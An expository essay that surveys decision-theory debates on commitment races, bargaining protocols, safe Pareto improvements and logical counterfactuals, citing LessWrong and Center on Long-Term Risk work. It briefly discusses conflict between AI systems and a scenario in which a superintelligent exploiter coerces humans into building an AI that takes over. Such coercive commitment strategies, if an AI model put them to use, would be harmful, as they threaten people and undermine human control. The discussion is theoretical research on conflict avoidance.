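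Another objection is that a commitment does nothing unless the other side learns of it, so a driver could wear a blindfold to keep the other from gaining anything by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that wearing a blindfold is also a commitment, because the driver binds herself to act on her prior beliefs in the hope that others will see this and adapt. If both drivers wear one, the outcome depends on what each already believed about the other, as it did with c.

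### Refusing to reward threats

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. His example is a version of the ultimatum game, in which two people share $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. If he thinks $5 each is fair and the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better by asking for $5. Making the demand earlier or more firmly doesn't change the calculation.

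In the game of Chicken above, a driver following the rule dares with a probability slightly above one quarter against a committed opponent. The opponent then expects slightly less than 4 × 3/4 = 3, the payoff if neither had committed. To remove the incentive to commit, the driver accepts an expected payoff of about 0.75 instead of 1. If everyone expected uncommitted drivers to follow this rule, nobody would gain by committing.

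The rule also reduces the losses from disagreements about fairness. In the $100 example, the second system would reject a demand for $67 only about a quarter of the time.

Dai is less sure that a good solution exists, even in theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and says he and others have got stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a decision theory, even one as informal as his first description of UDT1.1. The equal split is an obvious standard of fairness in the ultimatum game, but when agents have different resources, values and options, the rule needs a definition of a fair outcome, which neither FDT nor UDT provides. Dai thinks the real solution might be everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as possible, or a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that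 there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve, and said he had only been describing properties a solution should have.

The rule also deters only agents that expect their opponents to follow it. An agent that thinks most opponents will give in may reasonably commit to a high demand, then meet one that refuses when both are already bound. Committing to a threat against an opponent already known to refuse would be a mistake, but this agent committed before it knew. It may even have avoided learning more, to protect its bargaining position.

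Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Two people live on a desert island, and one, who is known always to carry out his threats, has enslaved the other by threatening to blow up the island. The slave makes himself into someone who ignores all threats, so normally nobody would have a reason to threaten him. But the master forgets about the change, threatens him over a coconut, and blows them both up when he refuses. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the slave to acquire this disposition, but irrational to ignore the threat. A follower of UDT would say that ignoring the threat was rational too, and would count the explosion as a drawback of the policy, as defenders of FDT do with MacAskill's bomb.

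### Different priors among very capable agents

Soto argues that greater intelligence may not remove the problem. He imagines a player who checks what Yudkowsky considers fair and punishes him in proportion to how far that is from the player's own standard. If Yudkowsky made the best response, he would adopt the player's standard. The player treats Yudkowsky's standard of fairness as Yudkowsky treats demands for $6, and Soto sees no neutral reason why one policy should succeed and the other fail.

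Yudkowsky replied that sufficiently intelligent agents wouldn't play a game in which the winner is whoever reasons at the higher level, and would choose policies that give opponents no incentive to out-think them. Soto accepts that such policies are possible but asks why most highly capable agents would choose them. Wanting a policy that doesn't reward greater sophistication reflects a view about fairness that an agent might not share. If an AI thinks, early in its development, that most others will simulate it and make the best response, it has reason to be stubborn. If its prior leads it to commit before checking this belief, it may never find out that it was wrong. Soto connects this to the trade-off between learning and updatelessness.

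Soto thinks it is reasonable to assume, as people often do, that AI systems far more capable than humans will solve problems that humans can't, but only when the difficulty of the task stays the same. Beating a human at Go is such a task, but beating a copy of oneself is not, because the copy improves too. Bargaining resembles the second task, because every improvement in the agents' ability to coordinate may come with an improvement in their ability to gain a larger share. They could still coordinate if their ability to coordinate improves faster, but that needs a separate argument.

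Soto considers whether competition would favor one kind of agent. An agent that fixes its policy early may win a great deal if its prior is right and lose badly if it is wrong. Agents that keep learning can avoid that kind of loss and so might survive longer, much as cautious gamblers outlast those who stake everything on the bet with the highest expected return. But agents that keep learning may also lose most of their resources to exploiters. In 2024, Soto thought it less than 50 per cent likely that most such systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily with each other.

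That is a judgement rather than a calculation. Soto is more hopeful about practice than about theory, because real agents may have similar enough priors to recognize that most thinking about cooperation is safe. One reader proposed that agents should first try to agree on a joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, and punish only those who refuse. Soto replied that this works if all the agents start out confident enough that the others will take part. With the payoffs above, the coin toss would give each driver 2.5 on average, compared with the 2 they expect from the race. But a driver who thinks c is below 0.375 expects more than 2.5 from committing, and so may not wait for the coin toss.

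### Making a commitment before looking at the other agent

The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) argues that agents don't have to hurry to commit. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to the post, an agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too long for others to simulate. Until then, it can keep thinking, provided it doesn't look at the other agent.

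The post adds a way to limit the damage when the resulting commitments are slightly incompatible. Suppose each of two agents commits to taking 51 per cent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each agent's losses lead it to punish the other further, but each punishment is smaller than the last, and the process ends with 47 per cent each. The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk, because against a firm opponent it would still keep the 49 per cent it could have had by agreeing.

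This works well for small disagreements, but the losses grow quickly. If both agents demand t per cent and apply the same rule, each ends up with 200 − 3t per cent. Demands of 55 per cent leave each with 35, demands of 60 leave 20, and demands of about 67 leave nothing. The post assumes that very intelligent agents would guess each other's demands closely, but Soto questions this assumption.

Within days, the post's author had become less confident and put the chance that the solution works at 75 per cent, because an agent deciding what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other agent accurately enough to be influenced by it. The author then found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could turn itself into the equivalent of a rock with an ultimatum, which will never change its demand. It seems sensible to refuse such demands so that nobody has a reason to become a rock. But an agent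 could make an exception and yield to any rock that became one without knowing about the exception. Yielding to these rocks seems to create no incentive, since they didn't act because of the exception. If many agents reason like this, becoming a rock is profitable for anyone who does it in ignorance of the exception, and the commitment race begins again.

A commenter argued that the exception is a mistake because refusing a rock's demand punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even though the rock can no longer decide anything. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid their origins, others would come to suspect and refuse all rocks. The author thought this might be right. At first it had seemed impossible for a sophisticated agent's refusal to influence a simpler agent that couldn't simulate it, but the sophisticated agent's reasoning might consist of simpler steps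 that the simpler agent could anticipate.

Whether an agent should refuse therefore depends on whether the rock's earlier decision depended on the agent's policy. FDT calls this subjunctive dependence, and agents who draw the dependence graph differently will disagree about which rocks to resist. The author now claims only that the scheme might stop a small overlap between commitments from turning into a disaster.

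### Delaying the moment when a commitment becomes binding

A protocol called Boomerang tries to give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Its name comes from a game of Chicken in which a steering wheel that a driver has thrown out of the window comes back, giving her a last chance to catch it. Agents register commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records when each one arrived. The main rules are these:

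1. Every commitment has a trial period of fixed length and becomes binding only when the period ends.
2. Before then, the agent decides whether to keep or withdraw the commitment. It submits this decision in an encoded form that nobody else can read until the trial period is over. Anyone who does learn the decision early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent may make its decision depend on another agent's decision only if its own trial period ends later.

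Suppose Alice commits to daring, and Bob does the same one second later, before he has seen her commitment. In ordinary Chicken they would crash. Under Boomerang, Bob learns during the trial period that he was second. He can submit the decision "withdraw if Alice doesn't", while Alice, who was first, can't make her decision depend on his, so she keeps her commitment and he swerves.

A fourth rule lets them improve on this result. In the protocol's example, Alice gets 10 and Bob loses 20 if she dares and he swerves. Bob offers to declare Alice the braver driver and pay her 1 if both stop, which would give her 11 and cost him only 1. Alice can accept safely because the rule lets her make her withdrawal depend on Bob's later promise.

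Boomerang assumes that agents will use the shared system and make no binding commitments outside it, which its designer considers the hardest part. Bob could also keep his commitment, hoping that Alice will back down or that he will gain a reputation for ruthlessness. Agents might evade the second rule by delegating their decisions to a trusted intermediary. The protocol orders commitments by clock time, but an agent could have reasoned about the others and settled on an inflexible policy before it registered anything. Boomerang would help agents who meet and communicate, but not those who only predict each other.

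Infra-Bayesian haggling is a proposal for agents who play the same game many times. It builds on the infra-Bayesian agents described earlier, whose hypotheses cover only part of their environment. Roughly, each agent starts with a hypothesis under which it can expect a high payoff and acts on it. If the results refute the hypothesis, the agent moves to one with a lower expected payoff. The hope is that the agents' demands fall until they are compatible, at an outcome where no agent could do better without another doing worse. This requires many rounds and survivable mistakes, so it offers little protection in a single game where the first crash is fatal. An agent that lowers its demands slowly might also gain at the expense of one that lowers them quickly, so agents could race to commit to lowering theirs slowly.

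### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach tries to make failure to agree less harmful without changing the agents' demands. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were. In *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization concerned with conflict between AI systems, traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

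DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives two main examples. With simulated conflict, agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting. With a surrogate goal, an agent builds a successor that cares slightly more about something new, such as a particular heap of pebbles, than about what the agent originally valued, such as its factory. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor then does better to threaten the pebbles. The successor gives in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal, but if it refuses, the agent loses only some pebbles.

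Neither method requires the agents to agree on what is fair. Two agents who would demand incompatible shares can keep their demands and still avoid the war. This is an advantage over the other remedies, most of which depend on the agents having similar standards or similar expectations of each other.

In the game of Chicken, an agreement that makes the crash harmless can leave both drivers worse off. Suppose they agree to replace the crash with an outcome worth 1 to each, the same as the payoff for swerving against a driver who dares. If each still commits half the time, both expect 2.25 instead of 2. But if the other driver commits with probability c, committing is now worth 4 − 3c and waiting is still worth 3 − 2c, so committing is better unless the other driver is certain to commit too. If the drivers respond to these new incentives, both always commit and each gets 1, less than the 2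 they expected before the agreement.

The drivers therefore need some assurance that the agreement won't lead to more aggressive bargaining. DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that could provide it. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not joined the agreement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not join. An agent satisfies the first condition but not the second if it demands 60 per cent whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known beforehand that the other side would not join. Researchers don't agree on whether the second condition is necessary.

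Both conditions are counterfactual. If an agent is a program that takes the other side's decision as an input, anyone who can run the program can check the first condition by changing that input. Checking the second may require knowing what the agent's designers would have done with different expectations, which can't be learned by running the finished program.

Agents may not want to join an agreement even if it would benefit everyone. They may fear that those who stay out will bargain harder against members, or they may insist on different agreements and so recreate the original bargaining problem. According to DiGiovanni, he and his colleagues found conditions in 2024 under which agents would each prefer to join the same agreement and none would end up worse off than if it had accepted the others' demands in full. Their proof assumes that the agents commit independently, that they can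 verify how each other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that they don't expect those who stay out to punish those who join. The first assumption leaves an important gap for a theory of commitment races, because an agent in a race tries to influence what others commit to by moving first. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this assumption, but the details remain to be checked.

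Even finding a suitable agreement can be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied three settings to see how hard it is to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists. They found efficient methods for some cases and proved that others are computationally hard.

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without anyone's help, but he worries that early systems or their developers could rule them out by mistake. A developer might, for example, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda proposes testing whether current models recommend such commitments, working out when agents would want to join agreements, and persuading AI companies to keep the option open. *Evals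 for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how to run the tests, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports further progress since April. This approach does not determine what agents should demand. DiGiovanni regards that as a strength because the agreements work with many different bargaining strategies, but a specification of UDT would have to include the strategy an agent uses.

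### Kokotajlo's doubt about simple algorithms

In later discussion with Dai, Kokotajlo suggested that there may be no simple algorithm in the same family as CDT, EDT and UDT that does well among many different agents who learn about each other and can modify themselves. He thought most people might outperform the best such algorithm, though he still hoped to be wrong.

Kokotajlo therefore wants to consider other kinds of procedure. One is to imagine an unusually wise person without their remaining faults, and give them a secure place to think, powerful tools and perhaps the ability to copy themselves. Another is an agent that maximises expected utility but refuses any action that a built-in test identifies as letting itself be exploited. A critic objected that this protects the agent only if would-be exploiters respond sensibly to its refusal, and they might have adopted their own rules against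 compromising. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that never gives in could still be hurt by opponents who gain nothing from hurting it.

He also suggested that an agent could keep improving its general knowledge while avoiding detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to, until it had found a good way to bargain. This might avoid part of the problem of when to stop learning, but the agent would need to recognize dangerous topics without exploring them.

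Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic about the outcome. Aggressive commitments are most tempting to an agent that expects to meet only consequentialists. If many agents have inherited or learned defences against exploitation, bullies will waste resources on fights, and others may unite against them. He points out that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

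Dai is more worried because he thinks humans are bad at resisting threats, and that AI systems that learn from humans or defer to them could be just as bad. A human exploiter has to keep his victims alive and working, but a superintelligent one could demand that they build an AI with its values and let that AI take over. Kokotajlo accepted that AI systems that defer to people might have human weaknesses, and he kept commitment races among his main priorities.

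If he is right about simple algorithms, copying a wise person's judgement may be better than following a formula. But a description of such a person doesn't determine what she would demand, or how long she would think before demanding it.

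## Whether the confusion about counterfactuals was dissolved

Chris Leong claimed most plainly that the puzzle about counterfactuals rests on a confusion. He compared it to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace its planks one by one until no originals are left. Whether it is still the same ship depends on how people decide to use the phrase "the same ship". Leong thought people construct counterfactuals too, since a deterministic universe contains only what actually happens. If so, nobody can discover what counterfactuals really are, and it is more useful to ask which definition suits which purpose.

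That would dissolve the confusion, because the original question would no longer need an answer. But someone who says the confusion is gone may mean any of four things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Who accepts it | Who rejects or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| A deterministic agent can sensibly consider acts it will not perform | Yudkowsky, Leong, Kocurek, Demski | Nobody in this debate |
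| No single counterfactual is the correct one | Leong, Demski | Philosophers who seek a correct general account |
| Rational counterfactual beliefs obey known constraints | Demski | Mennen, about Demski's main constraint |
| A known procedure produces the right counterfactuals | Some readers who think Pearl's causal graphs are enough | Yudkowsky and Soares, Leong, Demski, Dai |

Some readers favor Pearl's graphs. Leong replies that this method leads to CDT, which most LessWrong writers reject because of Newcomb's problem.

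Philosophers are still looking for better accounts of counterfactuals. Gallow's *Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* argues that the standard theories cause trouble for CDT in deterministic worlds, and proposes a different account of what counterfactual sentences mean. Fernandes's *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals* argues that the standard approach fails because it uses one relation both for working out what people can control and for reasoning from evidence. This is a good reason to doubt that one counterfactual fits every use, but there could still be a single correct one for each. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about control, so Fernandes's distinction doesn't settle it.

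An online comment, *I think there is "machinery that underlies counterfactual reasoning"*, rightly treats the remaining question, which counterfactuals make sense for decisions, as one for decision theory rather than for a general account of what counterfactuals are. Even if Leong is right that people construct counterfactuals, an agent facing the boxes would still need to know which construction to use.

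### A driver who did not swerve

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, in a small group that Nate Soares loosely mentored. In *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), he describes Soares's method for clearing up confusions. A researcher starts with an intuition that something is possible and another that it is impossible, then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until the two intuitions no longer conflict.

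One of the group's exercises was about free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and doesn't swerve. Asher feels able to swerve, but if the universe is deterministic, it seems Asher could not have. Kwa thought people were using "could" in two ways, and he didn't find the conflict exciting.

He later explained what this reaction misses. Someone can use one "could" for Asher's feeling of ability and another for what happens when a deterministic universe runs forward. Each intuition is then correct under its own definition, but the exercise becomes like arguing over whether a taco is a sandwich. Kwa thought that a person who kept both intuitions and examined the assumptions behind them might reach Yudkowsky's account of free will and go on to invent FDT. He found it hard to have the intuitions at all.

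A reader pointed out that a third sense of "could" is missing, namely what Asher could do counterfactually. Decision theory needs this sense because Asher's feeling of being able to swerve doesn't show what would follow from swerving, and running the universe forward shows only what follows from driving on.

Another reader objected that finding one consistent answer is not the same as removing a confusion. Yudkowsky's answer assumes determinism, which nobody can establish just by thinking. "Asher could have swerved because the universe isn't deterministic" is also consistent. Someone who sees only one solution will feel that the confusion is gone, but several answers may be right, or none.

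The point about determinism isn't much of a problem for FDT, because a program can be deterministic whatever the laws of physics are. The general point is a problem, because a reasoner that erases information so that more than one act is possible can reach either of two consistent models of Newcomb's problem, and these lead to different choices. Someone who has noticed only one of the models may think the question is settled.

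Kwa guesses that theories like FDT also began with two conflicting intuitions. It seems irrational to leave $1,000 behind when the boxes' contents are already fixed, but also to follow a theory that predictably leaves you poorer. On his account, researchers resolved the conflict by deciding that maximising utility under one's prior matters more than following principles that people had thought rational. That is a choice between standards, and a defender of CDT who prefers the other standard need not be confused.

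### Verdicts from 2021 to 2023

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski wrote that the problem had felt "mostly settled" to him for about a year. His view depended on some of the mathematics working out, and he lowered his confidence because he did not yet have a detailed theory, only a plan for the hybrid, which nobody had built.

Demski thought he had settled what kind of theory to look for, one in which counterfactual beliefs are subjective but rationality constrains them. He thought this might be all that decision theory needs to know about counterfactuals, if the mathematics succeeded. He therefore claimed that no single counterfactual is correct and that he knew some of the constraints, but he only hoped for a procedure.

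Two years later, Dai was much gloomier and no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track. He suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers by presenting this line of work as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized, rather than presenting FDT as a clear advance. He listed seven problems and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of them and most were "wide open".

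Only one of the seven problems on Dai's list is how to define logical counterfactuals. Others include commitment races and values that refer to oneself. Dai also asks how people should reason about their correlations with other agents, since UDT assumes an agent that can read its own source code. Another problem is how to reason about one's place among many observers. UDT turns disagreements about this into differences in preference, and Dai asks where those preferences come from. He had mostly stopped working on decision theory when he wrote the list, and he warned that it might be incomplete.

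Vanessa Kosoy, who works on infra-Bayesianism, replied that she wouldn't call the problems wide open. She thought they all came down to finishing her work on infra-Bayesian haggling and making sense of an awkward result in her theory of agents that are part of the physical world. One way to accept that result would be to say that experiences worse than death don't matter, but Kosoy disliked that option.

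When Dai asked for details, she found that some of what she had said about haggling was wrong. She also granted that the problems were open, but maintained that later work supported the intuitions behind UDT and many of its recommendations, even if none of the old formal versions was correct. Dai remained doubtful because, in his experience, philosophical solutions that look close tend to reveal new problems. Neither thought a finished theory existed, but they disagreed about how far away one was.

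### Explaining counterfactuals without using them

Leong called "What are counterfactuals?" a confused question and replaced it with the question of what counterfactuals are for, which he then struggled with for about a year. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, he makes this more concrete by asking why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as that the world would explode if he published his post. The obvious answer is that agents with crazy counterfactuals do worse than agents with sane ones.

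But this answer already uses counterfactuals, because it compares what would happen to an agent under one set of counterfactuals with what would happen under another. The comparison also needs a set of possible worlds. An agent that starts with some set W will usually judge that agents who base their decisions on W decide best, so the test confirms what the agent already believed about possibility.

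Leong concludes that people can understand counterfactuals only by using them. He doesn't think this circularity is fatal, since the alternative may be an assumption with no justification, and he wants people to be able to revise their starting point in light of evidence. But he admits that he couldn't see how to turn this insight into a concrete theory, or even explain how it helped. One reader replied that all knowledge is circular in this way and that counterfactuals are nothing special. If that's right, the circularity is no objection to Leong's account, but the account still doesn't specify which counterfactuals an agent should use.

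In January 2022, Leong offered $1,000 for the best post on the idea. The winning entry, *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”* by the LessWrong writer tailcalled, tries to escape part of the circle. It treats causality as real and counterfactuals as something people make up to ask questions about it. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the world determines which of them reproduce, without anyone having to imagine an alternative. If organisms that reason causally leave more descendants, that explains why humans reason causally, without any claim about what would have happened otherwise. Tailcalled acknowledges that the circle may return when someone tries to explain *why* those organisms left more descendants.

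The post also sketches a proof that anyone choosing a program for its consequences should choose one that follows CDT. The proof assumes unlimited computing power and a program that affects the world only through its outputs. tailcalled accepts that CDT can fail if the code is on a public website, where others can read it and predict what the program will do. This way of avoiding the circularity therefore works best where CDT and FDT agree.

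A commenter objected that judging whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) supports this objection. It answers the argument that EDT must be better than CDT because its followers leave Newcomb's problem richer. Weatherson says that for almost any two theories, each does better on average than the other in some cases, and he describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. To rank theories by their winnings, someone first has to decide which cases count.

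Another commenter thought that people blame counterfactuals for a problem that comes from self-reference. "If this battery had been charged, the torch would have worked" puzzles nobody, but counterfactuals become confusing when an agent reasons about its own output. Tailcalled liked this diagnosis. It narrows the problem but doesn't remove it for FDT and UDT, whose agents have to reason about their own outputs in every decision.

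### The comparison with probability

Demski's comparison with subjective probability is a good test of what a dissolution can achieve. Calling probability subjective was progress, even though it did not tell anyone which prior to use. So the lack of a procedure for finding counterfactuals does not show that Demski and Leong achieved nothing. But subjective probability also came with arguments that limit what a reasonable person can believe and theorems about how people come to agree.

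Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* traces Dutch book arguments for the basic laws of probability to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a man gives rain a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. He will pay $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.40 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost him $1.10 and exactly one of them will pay $1, so he loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. David Lewis gave a similar argument for conditionalization. Some points are still disputed, including Lopez-Wild's subject, whether a Dutch book can support the addition rule for infinitely many possibilities.

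Evidence also makes differences between priors matter less. Suppose one woman thinks about a coin as if she had already seen one head and one tail, and another as if she had seen nine heads and one tail. They initially assign heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. After they see 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, their probabilities are 0.500 and 0.504.

Counterfactuals have some support similar to the Dutch book arguments for probability, but it is weaker. Demski offers one firm axiom and a Dutch book argument, but the argument doesn't cover acts that the agent is certain it won't take.

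The logic of counterfactuals is also less settled than the basic laws of probability. "If cats could talk, they might complain a lot" seems to mean the same as "It's not true that if cats could talk, they would not complain a lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls even this equivalence controversial.

The comparison is weakest on learning. Demski says a theory of learning is important because it would explain why anyone should expect counterfactual reasoning to be correct. For the permissive version of his theory, he expects a learning result to need three assumptions: the agent faces no irreversible disasters, it gets enough feedback about what is valuable, and it faces no problems like Newcomb's. The third assumption excludes the main problem FDT was meant to solve.

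It is there because an agent can't learn from experiments alone whether the prediction varies with its choice, as in the repeated game with $1 and $10. Sam Eisenstat once defended an agent that keeps believing the prediction is fixed even though it finds $10 whenever it one-boxes. The agent might think that the predictor rewards one-boxing as an experiment but would not reward it as a settled choice. As long as the agent one-boxes only as an experiment, nothing it sees can refute this. The two women can always toss the coin again, but two agents who disagree about what two-boxing would have paid can both one-box forever without having to agree.

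Demski hopes that stronger constraints will remove this difficulty. He also suggests that a human supervisor could supply some of the missing evidence by correcting an agent's expectations about acts it didn't take. The supervisor could concentrate on expectations that look badly wrong instead of checking every option in every decision. But people aren't good at putting numbers on outcomes, and they may be no better than the agent at saying what a predictor would have done.

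The comparison therefore supports Demski's choice of research program more than it supports the claim that the matter is "mostly settled". The subjective theory's Dutch book argument has limited scope, and the theory has no proof of convergence in cases where CDT and FDT disagree.

People may also disagree about whether "it's subjective" is a satisfactory answer. Kosoy thinks the prior in her theory is plainly subjective. Agents with a given prior tend to do well in the kind of universe that prior expects, and no prior is best in every kind of universe. Dai said he would find it unsatisfying if the choice of prior turned out to be arbitrary.

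### An oracle for counterfactuals

The following thought experiment does not come from any of these writers. Suppose that an agent has an oracle that answers every counterfactual question correctly, by whatever standard turns out to be right. The agent names a possible world w and a policy f, and the oracle returns O(w, f), the outcome that f would lead to in w. The agent can then value a policy as

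EU(f) = Σ P(w) · U(O(w, f)), summed over all worlds w,

where P is its prior and U its utility function.

The oracle closes several gaps. In the five-and-ten problem, it reports that taking the $10 would pay $10, so the agent never has to rely on a spurious proof. At the troll's bridge, it reports that crossing for a good reason would be safe. In a prisoner's dilemma with a sibling, the agent can find out in which worlds the sibling's choice would change with its own, so it no longer needs a theory of similarity between algorithms.

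In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, two agents can have all their counterfactuals right and still disagree about whether to pay. The oracle confirms the payoffs, and paying is better if the agent gives heads a weight of more than 1/101. An agent that uses its original prior therefore pays, while one that has updated on tails refuses.

The oracle doesn't help with awareness growth either, because the agent has to name a world before asking about it. Alice can't ask how a crazy predictor would respond until she has thought of crazy predictors, and then she still has to decide how probable they are.

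In the game of Chicken with unseen commitments, the oracle can tell a driver whether the other driver's decision would change with hers. If it wouldn't, she still needs to know the probability that he has committed. But if she learns his choice before making her own, she can no longer commit without knowing what he did.

Kosoy gave a more general reason to expect this kind of problem to persist. Any sensible theory swerves when it plays Chicken against a rock that is certain to go straight, so the rock gets 4. If an ideal theory picked a unique outcome for every game, two copies of it would have to treat each other alike, for example by both swerving for 3 each or by tossing a shared coin for an average of 2.5. The rock would then do better against the theory than the theory does against itself, even though the theory makes no mistake about counterfactuals.

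In a similar case on Dai's list, a few CDT agents live among many UDT agents, nobody can tell them apart, and random pairs play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The UDT agents cooperate and the CDT agents defect. With the payoffs from the twin dilemma, a CDT agent earns $1,000 more on average than a UDT agent, however many CDT agents there are. The oracle would not persuade a UDT agent to defect if the other UDT agents would then defect too. One reply to Dai was that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that your choice is tied to theirs. That explains the CDT agents' advantage but gives them no reason to switch to UDT.

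An oracle that answered counterfactual questions would make commitment races easier to manage. An agent facing an ultimatum from an opponent that can no longer back down could ask whether the opponent would have committed itself if the agent's policy had been to refuse. Agents considering a safe Pareto improvement could check what the other side would have demanded under different expectations, but they would still need to decide what to demand themselves.

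Demski divides the subject in roughly the same way. He expects that solving counterfactuals would still leave two problems, logical updatelessness and rationality among several agents, and he lists the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken under the second. He also suspects that logical updatelessness may create serious problems for agents who interact, so the two problems may be hard to solve separately.

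A critic could say that the oracle makes these problems look more separate than they are. In the version of the mugging that uses a digit of pi, a policy of paying gets its value from a mathematically impossible world where the digit is odd. To evaluate the policy, the agent must know what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which is a logical counterfactual. So an agent that ignores a fact it has proved already needs a theory of logical counterfactuals. That theory must be broader than the one Newcomb's problem requires, because it has to cover arithmetic as well as the agent's own output.

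This is a good objection to working out logical updatelessness first and leaving counterfactuals for later. But it doesn't show that working out counterfactuals would be enough. Even if the oracle confirms that the predictor would have paid $10,000 had the digit been odd, the agent still has to decide how much weight to give a world it knows is impossible.

The critic might answer that this weight is also a counterfactual, since it is the probability the agent would have given to an odd digit if it had not done the calculation. The oracle could supply that probability, but often there would be more than one. In the game with a random 100-digit number, the oracle would report one probability for an agent that had considered only the number's size, and a higher one for an agent that had also ruled out 2 and 3 as factors. Both answers are correct, but the agent pays only if it uses the second.
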